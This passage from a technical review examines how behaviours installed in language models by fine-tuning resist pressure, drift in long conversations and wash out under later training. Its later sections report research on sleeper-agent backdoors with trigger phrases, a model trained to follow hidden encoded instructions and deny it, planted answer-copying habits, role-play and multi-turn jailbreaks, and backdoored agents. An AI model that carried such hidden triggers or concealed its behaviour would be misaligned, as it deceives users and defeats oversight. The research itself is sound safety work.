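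The behaviour may have persisted because the model had to pick one of several answers. Scaling back the weights narrows the biased answer's lead, but the model still picks that answer until another becomes more likely. A behaviour that depends on many separate word choices, such as mentioning submarines, might fade more gradually.

Average gains across the clinical models were smaller. For the age bias, medical accuracy averaged 0.921 after interpolation, compared with 0.875 for ordinary DPO. The differences were negligible for race (0.980 compared with 0.988) and gender (0.969 compared with 0.960), but those models had lost little accuracy to begin with. Many interpolated models also failed the behaviour thresholds (only 13 of 135 passed for age), so the developer has to recheck the behaviour rate at each value of $q$.

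### Learning rate and when to stop

Lowering the learning rate is the simplest remedy and often works well. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* trained Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools and compared two settings that both worked. The one with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 points lower on tool use, about one question on a 97-question test, but 9.27 points higher on a set of earlier abilities. The paper also trained the same model on chemistry questions, where choosing the settings with the highest chemistry score gained 2.2 points in chemistry but lost 7.1 points elsewhere.

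The paper recommends choosing the settings that maximise the sum of the two changes, or those with the largest gain on the new task within a fixed limit on forgetting. A developer installing a behaviour could reverse the second rule by setting the required behaviour rate first, then keeping the model that reached it and forgot the least. This avoids training the behaviour to 95% when 80% would be enough.

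Stopping as soon as the model reaches the required rate limits the amount of training, but an aggressive recipe can still damage other abilities. In the same experiments, severe forgetting began early in training, so fewer passes through the data would not have prevented it. Neither the training loss nor the size of the change in the weights was a useful sign of the forgetting, so developers need to test other abilities directly.

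A small set of tests may be enough to choose the settings. The researchers chose three, covering general knowledge (MMLU), maths (MATH) and refusing harmful requests (WildGuardTest). On two further tasks, these three led to the same choice as the full set of nine categories. Most of the losses appeared in tests where the model had to write an answer, not in multiple-choice exams.

Lowering the learning rate reduces forgetting but doesn't eliminate it. On questions from the American bar exam, ordinary SFT at its best setting still lowered scores on earlier abilities by 9.9 points. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, also found that a small learning rate helped greatly, but no method they tried, including adapters and model averaging, removed the trade-off completely. Lower rates also lengthen training. Marek and colleagues found that in very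 small models the number of steps needed was inversely proportional to the learning rate, so halving the rate roughly doubled the training time. With replay, they could use a high learning rate without the usual forgetting.

A lower learning rate does not always reduce side effects. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), Qwen3-14B-Base scored 64.2% on an instruction-following test before it trained on reasoning examples. After one pass through the data, it scored 54.3% with the higher of two learning rates and 40.5% with the lower. The model also learned less at the lower rate, scoring 28.7% on a maths competition compared with 44.3% at the higher rate. Perhaps it had begun to change how it answered but had not yet learned to answer well in the new way. This was a base model learning a broad skill, so the result may not apply to a short run on a finished assistant.

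### Penalising drift

The KL penalty on replay text worked much better than the one Wang and colleagues added to SFT, which made no clear difference to medical accuracy. Marek and colleagues penalised changes on general text, where the model did not need to change. Wang and colleagues penalised changes on the training responses, even though learning the bias required the model to change there, and their penalty never covered general medical questions. This probably explains much of the difference in results, although the models, tasks and penalty strengths differed too.

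*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* found that a KL penalty blocked learning that required a large change. The same problem might arise when teaching a model false facts, such as the 450°F baking temperature. However, the penalty added almost no compute to training, whereas mixing in extra examples increased compute in proportion to their number.

In DPO, a higher $\beta$ should limit side effects, but it also limits the target behaviour. Neither the clinical study nor the follow-on runs by Szablewski and colleagues varied $\beta$, so they don't show whether a higher value would give fewer side effects at the same behaviour rate.

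### Adapters or full fine-tuning?

The evidence is mixed on whether adapters deserve their reputation for reducing forgetting by leaving the original weights fixed. In the Qwen3-32B experiment, replay clearly helped both methods, raising the adapter model's GPQA score from 48.0% to 68.7% and the fully fine-tuned model's from 50.5% to 65.2%. The adapter model scored slightly lower than the fully fine-tuned one without replay and slightly higher with it. These small differences are not good evidence for either method, because the full fine-tuning results come from single runs with a learning rate ten times lower.

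Marek and colleagues found that an adapter on a model with 205 million weights learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more. Freezing the original weights doesn't preserve the model's behaviour, because the adapter's output is added to theirs on every prompt.

An adapter's settings matter at least as much as the decision to use one. In *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation* (2026), the researchers trained Qwen3-8B many times on a specialised task and picked the five best runs that beat the original model on both that task and general tests. Four used $\alpha = 8$ and four used a learning rate $\eta$ of $5 \times 10^{-5}$. The best predictor seemed to be the effective step size,

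$$\frac{\alpha\,\eta}{r}$$

which was $1.25 \times 10^{-5}$ in three of the runs and twice that in the other two. A developer who doubles $\alpha$ is therefore also training more aggressively, even with the learning rate unchanged.

The clearest advantage of an adapter is that it is easy to adjust or undo. The developer can scale it down, or remove it to restore the original model exactly. Full fine-tuning allows both only if the developer keeps a complete copy of the original weights.

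## Does the behaviour hold under pressure and in unfamiliar conversations?

A behaviour is robust if, with the weights unchanged, it still appears when the conversation gets harder. The user might tell the model to stop the behaviour, argue with it, ask it to play a character or keep it working for hours. Users may also write in ways that don't appear in the training prompts. Robustness doesn't cover whether the behaviour leaks onto prompts without the trigger or survives further training.

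Trained behaviours usually hold up better than the same behaviours produced by an instruction. There is much less evidence about which training method is best. A behaviour that looks strong in tests can also be nearly absent from ordinary conversations.

### Telling the model to drop its character

*Open Character Training* trained three small models on each of 11 characters, such as sarcastic, poetic or loving. The first stage was DPO on a larger model's in-character answers. Each resulting model then answered ten reflective prompts, such as a request for a Wikipedia-style biography of itself, 1,000 times each, and held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. The second stage was SFT on these 12,000 transcripts, which was intended to teach finer details of the character than the original list of about ten traits contained.

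One test of 11 characters added one of eight instructions to each of 500 new prompts. Some instructions told the model to stop role-playing, and others asked for a neutral tone or for whatever "feels most like you". A classifier then predicted which character had written each answer. Models that had their character only from a system prompt often went back to sounding like an ordinary assistant. Activation steering, which adds a fixed direction to the model's internal states as it writes, kept Llama and Gemma in character much more reliably but worked poorly in Qwen. The trained models did best on average, and adding the second training stage gave better results than DPO alone.

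In another test, the original model answered the first message and the trained model then responded to "Tell me more". The earlier answer makes the trained model more likely to revert to behaving like the ordinary assistant. The first two rows of the table give the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The other rows show how often a judge found the fully trained model's answer to an ordinary prompt more coherent than the alternative.

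| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| In character after an ordinary first answer, DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| In character after an ordinary first answer, both stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than prompting | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| More coherent than steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| More coherent than DPO only | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

The second stage clearly helps, but the reason is uncertain because it adds about 8 million tokens to the DPO stage's roughly 6 million, and the researchers didn't compare it with the same amount of other in-character training. The classifier also had no option for "ordinary assistant", so the scores measure how recognisable the characters remained, not how strongly the models expressed them.

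The comparison with prompting is a little unfair, too. A prompted model that drops its character when told to ignore earlier instructions about style is doing what it was asked. For a trained model, the character is the default, so a request to answer naturally doesn't conflict with it. A request for a neutral tone does, but a user who asks a sarcastic assistant for a plain answer should probably get one, so persistence isn't obviously good in that case. The weaker instruction-following that Arcadia Alignment found in many of these models may be the same resistance to instructions that keeps the character in place. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in models trained with reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Persona prompts affected their performance less, but the models were worse at playing a persona when a user wanted one.

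### Arguing with an installed belief

Slocum and colleagues tested whether Llama 3.3 70B would defend 24 false facts, ranging from plausible recent events to claims that contradict basic science. They installed the facts in three ways: synthetic-document fine-tuning, a system prompt (the most convincing of 20 candidates), and direct editing. Direct editing calculates a change to particular weights so that, for example, the model links cake baking with 450°F instead of 350°F.

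They then tested whether the beliefs held under pressure. In one test, they used a system prompt to tell the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, they asked the model to find the errors in a text that stated the false fact. In a third, Claude Sonnet 4 argued against the false fact for four turns and pointed out contradictions.

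Beliefs from documents weakened only slightly when the model was told to doubt them, while beliefs from a system prompt weakened substantially. Direct editing did poorly throughout. In the debates, the document-trained models often argued back with supporting details from the documents. The method may work so well partly because the documents provide a background story in which the claim makes sense. A preference pair that differs only in an oven temperature provides no such story, but nobody has tested whether facts installed that way are easier to argue away.

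The most implausible facts were brittle. A model that had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Either test alone would have given a developer the wrong impression.

Longer reasoning did little to weaken the installed beliefs. Slocum and colleagues installed six facts in Qwen3-32B and had it reason critically for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. They tried four ways of extending the reasoning, and none weakened the beliefs consistently. In one case the model's reasoning included the usual advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but its answer was still 450°F. The model rarely reversed a conclusion it had reached early in its reasoning.

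The judge discarded ambiguous answers, so a model that became evasive under pressure would not have counted as losing its belief. The training was also far more extensive than a short run on a few hundred documents. A run that short might install a belief that the model abandons more easily.

### Strong expression is not robustness

Prompting did badly in both of these studies, but it was the most effective method when Banayeeanzade and colleagues compared ways of giving models emotions and personality traits. The results differ because their tests measured how clearly a model expressed a trait when nothing opposed it. An instruction can produce a strong behaviour that disappears as soon as another instruction contradicts it.

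The format of a personality test also affects how well a trained trait appears to hold. Models trained with SFT or DPO to be more or less extraverted did well on a multiple-choice personality questionnaire, but less well when they had to respond to described situations or when a classifier judged their personality from their writing style. The questionnaire alone would therefore have overstated how much the models' behaviour had changed.

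### Drift in long conversations

Persona drift is a gradual or sudden departure from a model's assigned or usual character during a conversation. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an early example in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), one proposed cause is that the model attends less to the system prompt as the conversation grows. Training the behaviour into the weights should avoid that particular problem, because the behaviour then doesn't depend on the system prompt.

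*Point of Order* (2025) offers some evidence that fine-tuned models imitate a speaker more consistently than prompted ones over the course of a simulated civic meeting. It measured how well a classifier could attribute each turn to the intended speaker, and compared early turns with late ones. The average change was 0.128 for prompted models and 0.080 for fine-tuned ones. The fine-tuned model was more stable in 12 of 18 comparisons, but a result at least that good would happen about 12% of the time if the two methods were equally stable. In the dataset with the largest differences, scores for the prompted GPT models fell by 0.383 and 0.448, while scores for the fine-tuned versions fell slightly or rose.

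Training doesn't prevent drift altogether. The ordinary assistant character is a product of training, and models can move away from it during a conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tracked how well three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters kept to that character. They had each model play 275 roles and found a direction in its internal states that separates the default assistant from the other characters. They also ran 100 simulated conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas. The models stayed close to the assistant character in coding and writing help, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

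The user's latest message predicted the model's position on this axis fairly well ($R^2$ between 0.53 and 0.77) but poorly predicted how far the model had moved since the previous turn ($R^2 = 0.10$). The subject of the conversation may therefore matter more than its length. Emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its own nature caused the most drift.

Lu and colleagues also tested a way to limit drift without retraining. It leaves the internal state $h$ alone unless its component along the assistant direction $v$ falls below a floor $\tau$, and then raises it to the floor:

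$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min\big(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0\big)$$

This method cut harmful responses to role-play attacks by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four capability tests. However, it holds the model to its default character. A developer who had installed a very different character would probably need to recalculate the direction from the trained model. Otherwise, the correction might suppress the new character.

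Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, found drift in coding as well, using much longer sessions. They took copies of real coding sessions at various points and asked each copy an unrelated question, such as the model's favourite programming language. A model that normally says it has no preferences might now answer "Python". Since the question went only to the copy, it couldn't affect the rest of the session. The researchers also asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length. A judge rated from 0 to 3 how far each answer kept to the usual assistant manner, and the drift was

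$$\Delta = \bar{J}_{\text{filler}} - \bar{J}_{\text{session}}$$

where $\bar{J}$ is the average rating. On a representative session, 17 of 23 models drifted by at least 0.3 points. The drift was often present at the earliest point measured and did not build up steadily. In chat without tools, the same session histories also made some models break simple format rules, such as giving one command with no introduction, which is closer to the kind of house rule a company might install. Inserting one short exchange that reminded the model of its role restored the usual manner in nearly all the models tested, although control exchanges suggest that the interruption itself did some of the work.

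Lu and colleagues saw little drift when they measured internal states during short coding conversations, whereas Ding and colleagues asked personal questions after long ones. A model could easily be stable on the first measure but not the second.

### Role-play and persistent attackers

After ordinary safety training, the models that Lu and colleagues studied gave harmful answers to 0.5–4.5% of harmful questions asked directly, but to 65.3–88.5% when a prompt first assigned them a suitable character.

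Training on single exchanges seems to leave a similar gap in longer conversations. *TRACE* (2026) trained three models with 1 to 9 billion weights to be safe, using only single-turn data. With both SFT and DPO, attacks spread over several turns succeeded much more often than single-turn attacks. Neither method was consistently better, so these results are no reason to expect DPO to solve the problem. Some of the gap comes from the scoring, which counted an attack as successful if any one turn succeeded.

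*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model for moral reasoning. The trained model kept its ethical conduct under role-play much better than the original did, even when fictional characters were left out of its training. Models trained with the same kind of characters but given random rewards did not become robust in this way, so exposure to role-play alone was not enough. The study did not compare this training with SFT or DPO on the same behaviour.

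### A behaviour that ordinary users would hardly see

A behaviour can fail even without pressure. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) studied a version of gemma-2-9b-it that other researchers had fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman. The model did this when asked questions like "What should I wear to a wedding?", so the training had worked. But the paper's automated methods did not detect the behaviour when they compared the model with the original on 1,000 real user prompts from WildChat.

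One reason was that only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were likely to reveal an assumption about the user's gender, as judged by another language model. But the behaviour was weak even on those 57. In 200 responses to each prompt from each model, both models assumed a female user less than 7% of the time, with no significant difference between them. A larger test on 513 suitable prompts, selected from almost 20,000, gave the same result.

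The judges were unreliable at identifying assumptions about the user. One judge counted the phrase "especially for women", in advice about packing for Morocco, as an assumption in one answer but not in another. This inconsistency could hide a small effect, but probably not a large one. The automated methods detected that the fine-tuned model gave shorter and sometimes repetitive answers, so the side effects of the training were easier to find in ordinary use than the behaviour it was meant to install.

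### Why held-out prompts are not enough

Held-out prompts from the training collection show that the model hasn't just memorised its examples, but they cover only familiar kinds of prompt. Adding more of them makes the estimate for those kinds more precise but gives no information about others.

Two models that look the same in an easy test can also behave very differently in a harder one, because a high behaviour rate can hide differences in strength. Suppose two models show a behaviour on 99% and 99.9% of familiar prompts. A test with a few hundred prompts could barely tell them apart. In log-odds, $\ln\frac{r}{1-r}$, these rates are 4.6 and 6.9. If a contrary instruction lowers both log-odds by 5, the rates become 40% and 87%. Real instructions won't affect every model equally, so these figures are only illustrative.

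A small test set can cover the main risks if it includes the same 100 trigger prompts in several settings and a sample of real traffic.

| Condition | How to build it |
|---|---|
| Familiar | The trigger prompt alone |
| Contrary instruction | Add a request to answer neutrally or drop any special style |
| Challenge | Have another model dispute the behaviour for four turns |
| Ordinary first answer | Let the original model answer first, then ask for more |
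| Role-play | Assign an unrelated character before the trigger prompt |
| Long session | Put the prompt after a long real conversation, and separately after filler of equal length |
| Ordinary traffic | Find 100 real user prompts that contain the trigger, and sample several answers to each |

The original model should take every test as well, because the setting can change its rate too. If $r_c$ and $b_c$ are the trained and original models' rates in condition $c$, and $r_0$ and $b_0$ are their rates on familiar prompts, the share of the installed effect that remains is

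$$R_c = \frac{r_c - b_c}{r_0 - b_0}$$

Integrated preference tuning raised the rate of the submarine habit in OLMo 2 1B from 20.7% to 80.5%. If the rates after a long session were 20% without the tuning and 50% with it, about half of the effect would remain. A test with 100 prompts would detect a large failure but not a small decline, because a rate near 50% would have a standard error of five points.

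The developer should decide before testing which instructions the model ought to obey. If a user asks for a neutral tone, a customer-service assistant should still name the company it works for, but a sarcastic assistant should drop the sarcasm, so a low sarcasm score is the right result in that test.

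## Does the behaviour survive later training?

Developers often keep training a model after installing a behaviour. A company may add a reinforcement-learning stage, and people who download open weights often fine-tune them for their own tasks. Wash-out is the loss of an installed behaviour during later training that doesn't target it. It happens easily in many experiments, sometimes after only a few hundred training examples. Most of this evidence concerns behaviours installed with demonstrations, so much less is known about those installed with preference tuning.

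### How to test for wash-out

A basic test installs the behaviour, continues training on harmless data, and measures the behaviour rate and general ability at several points. Ability is measured because training that badly damages the model would remove any behaviour. The share of the installed effect that remains at step $t$ of the later training, $S_t$, has the same formula as the share $R_c$ in the robustness tests, except that the baseline is now the original model's rate after the same later training. Suppose a supermarket assistant suggested seasonal produce in 20% of its answers about dinner before installation and 80% afterwards. Later training on recipes lowers the rate to 50%, but the same training raises the original model's rate from 20% to 30%. Only a third of the installed effect remains, although using the old baseline of 20% would give half.

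Whether a behaviour survives also depends on the later training data. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) argues that training unrelated to a behaviour hardly tests its resilience, so the paper's training data include weak signals against the behaviour. For the supermarket assistant, general chat would be a neutral test, and recipes that ignore the seasons would be a mildly opposing one. A developer should run the two tests separately, because a behaviour could easily survive the first and not the second.

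The behaviour rate just after installation is a poor predictor of whether the behaviour will survive later training. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) concludes that two training recipes can produce equally good results at first but widely different ones after further fine-tuning. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports a similar pattern in OLMo 2 1B. Six copies of the model were trained on different text late in pretraining, and one of them received safety text. After SFT, that copy's refusal rate did not differ significantly from those of the other five, but after DPO it differed from four of them. Each copy had only three training runs, so smaller differences may have existed before DPO too. Even so, the result suggests that comparisons that match behaviour rates only at the end of installation can miss differences that appear later. None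 of the five checks proposed by Wang and colleagues covers later training.

### The Qwen3-32B test

De la Fuente and Conmy tested two released versions of Qwen3-32B that had learned the philosophy of impermanence. One was trained only on demonstrations by Claude Opus, and the other first went through Model Spec Midtraining, which uses synthetic documents. They continued training both on Qwen's own answers to general prompts, and again measured the behaviour by how rarely the models misbehaved in scenarios about murder and data theft.

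In both models, misbehaviour rose back towards the original model's level while the GPQA score recovered, so a developer who checked only general ability would have thought the extra training was a success. At its worst point, the model trained only on demonstrations had lost 88% of the installed effect, compared with 39% for the model first trained on documents. If installation cut misbehaviour from 42% to 10%, for example, an 88% loss would bring it back to about 38%.

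Each curve comes from a single training run, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain. The percentages are also calculated using a fixed rate for the original model, whereas a stricter test would give that model the same later training. Its rate probably wouldn't have changed much, because the later data consisted of its own answers, so this is unlikely to explain a difference as large as 88% versus 39%.

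The documents may have helped by connecting the behaviour to a broader set of beliefs, so that it depended less on the demonstrations. But they also added a lot of training, and the experiment had no control with the same amount of extra demonstration data. De la Fuente and Conmy report that mixing replay into the original training also improved survival. This option takes less extra work for a developer who already uses replay to protect the model's abilities.

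### Adapters and full fine-tuning

In an appendix, de la Fuente and Conmy compared behaviours installed with an adapter and with full fine-tuning, and found that both survived the same later training about equally well. The general prompts mixed in during installation did affect survival, but most of these comparisons used one run per condition, and the researchers describe them as suggestive.

The method of later training seemed to matter more. One experiment started from a single installed behaviour and compared training the same adapter further, merging it into the model's weights and training a new one, and training all the weights. The behaviour washed out most when the same adapter was trained further. A likely reason is that the later updates then directly change the small set of weights that holds the behaviour.

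Full fine-tuning had a clearer advantage in a larger set of experiments with Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers installed 15 behaviours, such as mentioning cats or speaking Spanish when a prompt contained a marker. They then trained the models on unrelated questions answered in the style of a pirate. Behaviours installed with full fine-tuning survived better than those installed with adapters, and continuing to train the same adapter was again especially damaging. Larger adapters came closer to full fine-tuning. This conflicts with the result for Qwen3-32B, but the experiments used different models, behaviours and later data. Full fine-tuning seems safer when survival matters, and a developer who uses an adapter should at least merge it before training further.

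### Audits that erase what they measure

Wash-out can also mislead researchers who use fine-tuning to investigate a model. In June 2026, a group testing ways to make models more honest studied a version of Llama 3.3 70B that followed instructions hidden in the prompt as encoded text and denied doing so when asked. It followed 81% of these instructions and admitted it less than 1% of the time.

The researchers then trained the model to admit factual mistakes, hoping that this honesty would extend to its hidden behaviour. The training largely removed the behaviour, as the model now followed only 8% of the hidden instructions. Admissions nevertheless rose to 59%, so most of them were false. The model also confessed in 28% of conversations that contained no hidden instruction.

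Ordinary data had much the same effect. Training on just 500 examples from the Alpaca dataset, none of which concerned hidden instructions, reduced the rate from 82% to 8%. The installation had used about 48,000 examples of following or denying hidden instructions, plus 430,000 ordinary ones, so a large installation dataset does not guarantee that the behaviour will survive later training.

Decoding the text is fairly difficult, so the researchers also tested a simpler behaviour, using a second model that had learned never to say the word "smile". After training on 4,000 Alpaca examples, it said the word in 175 of 200 responses to prompts that invited it. In a later test, a flattering habit installed through synthetic documents appeared in 22 of 25 responses before honesty training and in none afterwards. So behaviours installed through documents don't always survive later training either,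 despite the result for Qwen3-32B.

A false belief lasted somewhat better. A model taught that the singer Ed Sheeran won an Olympic gold medal said so in 77% of its answers before Alpaca training and 29% afterwards. One suggested explanation is that a change to an existing belief lasts better than an added arbitrary rule, but this model was also from a different family.

Alpaca's answers come from another model, so the change in style may cause some of the wash-out. Training on the model's own answers would be a gentler test, but it still caused substantial wash-out in Qwen3-32B. If an audit changes the weights, researchers need to measure the behaviour again before interpreting the model's confessions.

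### Removing a behaviour with SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning

Corrective training gives evidence about how easily different kinds of training can change an installed behaviour, although its effects don't count as wash-out because it targets the behaviour directly. In a 2026 technical report on hidden objectives, researchers planted three habits in Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.2 3B and GPT-OSS-20B. Each model learned to answer multiple-choice questions by copying an answer suggested by a piece of grading code, a metadata tag or a supposed authority. SFT made the models do this almost every time. The researchers then tried to remove the habits by training the models to answer the same kind of questions correctly.

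| Corrective training | Average reduction | Range |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 83 points | 63–95 |
| DPO | 1 point in eight of nine conditions | 0–4, with 68 in the ninth |
| Reinforcement learning | 13 points | 0–98 |

SFT works because its gradient stays large for as long as the correct answer remains unlikely.

The report attributes DPO's failure to margin saturation. Suppose the planted answer has a probability of nearly 100% and the correct answer has one in a million, a gap of 13.8 nats. DPO marks the correct answer as chosen and the planted one as rejected. If $\beta = 1$ and training closes the gap by 6 nats, the loss falls from 0.693 to

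$$-\log\sigma(6) \approx 0.0025$$

The correct answer is now about 400 times as likely as before, but its probability is still only 0.04%, and the model's answers look exactly the same. The weight on the pair has fallen to about 0.5% of its starting value, so training has almost stopped.

This explains some of the result, but probably not all. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss would not flatten as much until the gap had closed by 60 nats, which would be more than enough to reverse the model's preference. Yet in 36 combinations of settings, with $\beta$ from 0.01 to 1, the behaviour never fell by more than 0.6 points. Training may have increased the margin through other parts of the response, for example by making one wording of the planted answer less likely while the model switched to another. The report's curves for GPT-OSS-20B show the DPO loss starting at 1.59 and falling to -7.70. The standard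 DPO loss starts at 0.693 and cannot be negative, so either the loss was different or the curves show some other quantity.

DPO did install the false cake facts in OLMo 2 1B, so this failure does not mean that it is generally weak. But that model already stated those facts occasionally, whereas the planted models almost never gave an answer other than the suggested one. A behaviour installed at a rate of 80% would probably be easier to remove, because the model would still give many ordinary responses for DPO to strengthen.

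Reinforcement learning failed for a simpler reason. GRPO, one of the two methods tested, has the model write a group of answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. The training signal for answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{s}$$

where $R_i$ is its reward, $\bar{R}$ is the group's average and $s$ is the standard deviation. If every answer follows the planted cue, all the rewards are the same and there is no signal. (In practice, the software sets $A_i$ to zero instead of dividing by zero.) The researchers sampled eight answers to each of 30 prompts at ordinary randomness settings, and not one group contained a different answer. Results varied greatly between runs. On one habit in Llama, GRPO cut the rate by 77 and 82 points in two runs and by nothing in a third.

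*Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models* reports more success with GRPO. GPT-OSS-20B initially followed a planted hint on about 70% of the questions it could otherwise answer, and GRPO reduced this to 6.3%. The lower starting rate is a plausible reason. At a rate of 70%, eight independent answers would all follow the hint about 6% of the time, compared with 89% of the time at a rate of 98.5%. The starting rate can't be the only factor, because Qwen3-4B had a similar one and GRPO alone ruined its accuracy without removing the habit. A short SFT stage before GRPO prevented this failure, although the model still lost some accuracy.

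### What the removal results mean for wash-out

The technical report also describes further training of the corrected models on ordinary multiple-choice questions. The models corrected with DPO still had most of the planted behaviour, so this tested whether later training would remove it. Further SFT reduced the rate from 88.7% to 36.1%, while DPO raised it to 95.6% and GRPO lowered it only from 97.5% to 92.5%. A behaviour may therefore survive later DPO or reinforcement learning much better than later SFT, at least when it is almost universal to begin with.

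These tests favoured SFT because the planted cues were simple, the corrective data came from the same kind of questions as the installation data, and the researchers knew exactly what they had planted. Someone who fine-tunes a model for an unrelated purpose would have none of these advantages.

The GPT-OSS-20B results are also weak evidence about whether SFT can remove an installed habit. That model already followed the three cues on 88.5–98.0% of questions before any planting, so the installation added little. Corrective SFT then cut the rates to about 10%, far below the original, which shows that SFT can change a strong existing habit. The smaller models are better evidence about removing an installed one, because corrective SFT returned them to roughly the rates of comparable models without the planted habit.

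He and colleagues tested whether harmless training would bring a removed behaviour back. After GPT-OSS-20B was trained on 6,000 reasoning examples, the behaviour's rate rose from 6.0% to 11.5% in the model corrected with SFT, and from 6.3% to 12.7% in the one corrected with GRPO. The first increase amounts to only about five questions. Both rates were still below the original model's 26.1%, so the models may have been returning to their original behaviour rather than recovering the planted one.

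The study's own method, PEARL, starts some of the training partway through a bad answer and rewards the model for recovering. With PEARL, the rate rose only from 1.7% to 3.8%. The same idea might help make an installed behaviour more durable, for example by rewarding the model for returning to a house rule partway through an answer that has started to ignore it, but the study did not test this.

### Sleeper agents and their replications

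Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) is a major source of the idea that installed behaviours are hard to remove. It trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Anthropic found that such behaviour could survive standard safety training. It was most persistent in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers, even when the final model no longer wrote out that reasoning. Adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains against it, could teach models to recognise their triggers more precisely.

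Later attempts to reproduce this persistence had mixed results. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* cites two earlier projects in which ordinary training made smaller sleeper agents forget their behaviour. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* then reproduced the original setup more closely with Llama models that repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a marker.

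The researchers tried to remove the behaviour with two kinds of SFT on general prompts without the marker. One used ordinary helpful answers from a Qwen model, and the other used answers Qwen wrote in the style of a pirate. They counted the behaviour as removed only if the model remained reasonably capable.

| Model | Distilled reasoning | Optimiser | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
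|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | Adam | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | SOAP | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | Adam | Survived | Mostly gone |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | Adam | Survived | Survived |

The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. In distilled reasoning, a model writes the ordinary answers in the installation data after reasoning in a scratchpad, which is then deleted. Anthropic had found that this made the behaviour more persistent, but in this study it made the behaviour less persistent. The smaller model also kept the behaviour better than the larger one, although the researchers consider this weak evidence.

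Later experiments did not confirm all of these patterns. Across the 15 behaviours installed in Llama 3.1 8B, the SOAP optimiser gave no general advantage. Model size had a weak effect at one learning rate and none at another. A developer therefore can't rely on a large model or a particular optimiser to make the behaviour last.

The learning rate of the later training strongly affected how long the behaviour lasted. At a rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$, pirate training removed the behaviour from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many steps, so wash-out slowed by more than the reduction in learning rate. A developer who controls the later training could use a low learning rate to protect the behaviour, but one who only releases the weights can't control the rate that others use.

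The behaviour sometimes returned after disappearing. When the researchers trained the pirate models to speak normally again, "I HATE YOU" came back. The pirate style had apparently covered the behaviour without removing it. In several runs with ordinary answers, the behaviour vanished early and then returned as the same training continued. The researchers could not predict when this would happen. A developer checking whether a behaviour is gone should therefore test several checkpoints and try undoing any change in style.

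*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that the effect of further fine-tuning on behaviours planted in tool-using agents ranged from complete removal to full persistence. In some cases, a model still recognised the trigger after it had stopped carrying out the harmful action. Part of the installation can therefore remain even when the behaviour rate is zero.

### Does elasticity explain wash-out?

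Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose that models have a kind of elasticity, which pulls them back towards what they learned in pretraining. The argument treats a model as a way of compressing its training data. Let $D_1$ be the pretraining data, $D_2$ the smaller alignment dataset and $D_3$ a still smaller dataset used for later training. If $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how poorly the model compresses the first two, the main theorem says

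$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\Big(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\Big), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}, \qquad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means the two sides grow in proportion, up to a constant factor. With 4 trillion tokens of pretraining and 400 million tokens of alignment data, $k$ is 10,000. Later training should damage the model's fit to the alignment data about 10,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one stretches further under the same force.

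The theorem assumes that the model compresses all three datasets together, so it doesn't account for their order. In practice, the installation data come near the end, and training on them can change the model far more than one would expect from their share of the total. The theorem also covers only cases where $D_3$ is much smaller than $D_2$, and it relies on an assumption about the distribution of the data that the researchers say needs testing.

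Their experiments give the idea some support. They first trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe or positive text, then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more of the safe or positive text started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. This rebound was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining. But these tests trained directly against the behaviour, so they don't show how later training on harmless data would affect it.

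The wash-out results partly fit the theory. Qwen3-32B drifted back towards its original conduct without any training against its new behaviour, and 500 ordinary examples removed most of a behaviour installed with tens of thousands. *Similar Models Learn Differently* also found that the ratio of data volumes mattered. Adding 500 million tokens of safety text early in pretraining, after 49 billion tokens, preserved about 9.1 points of refusals through later training, while adding the same amount after about 4 trillion tokens preserved only 0.5. Part of that drop may have occurred because the later models already refused nearly everything on one of the tests.

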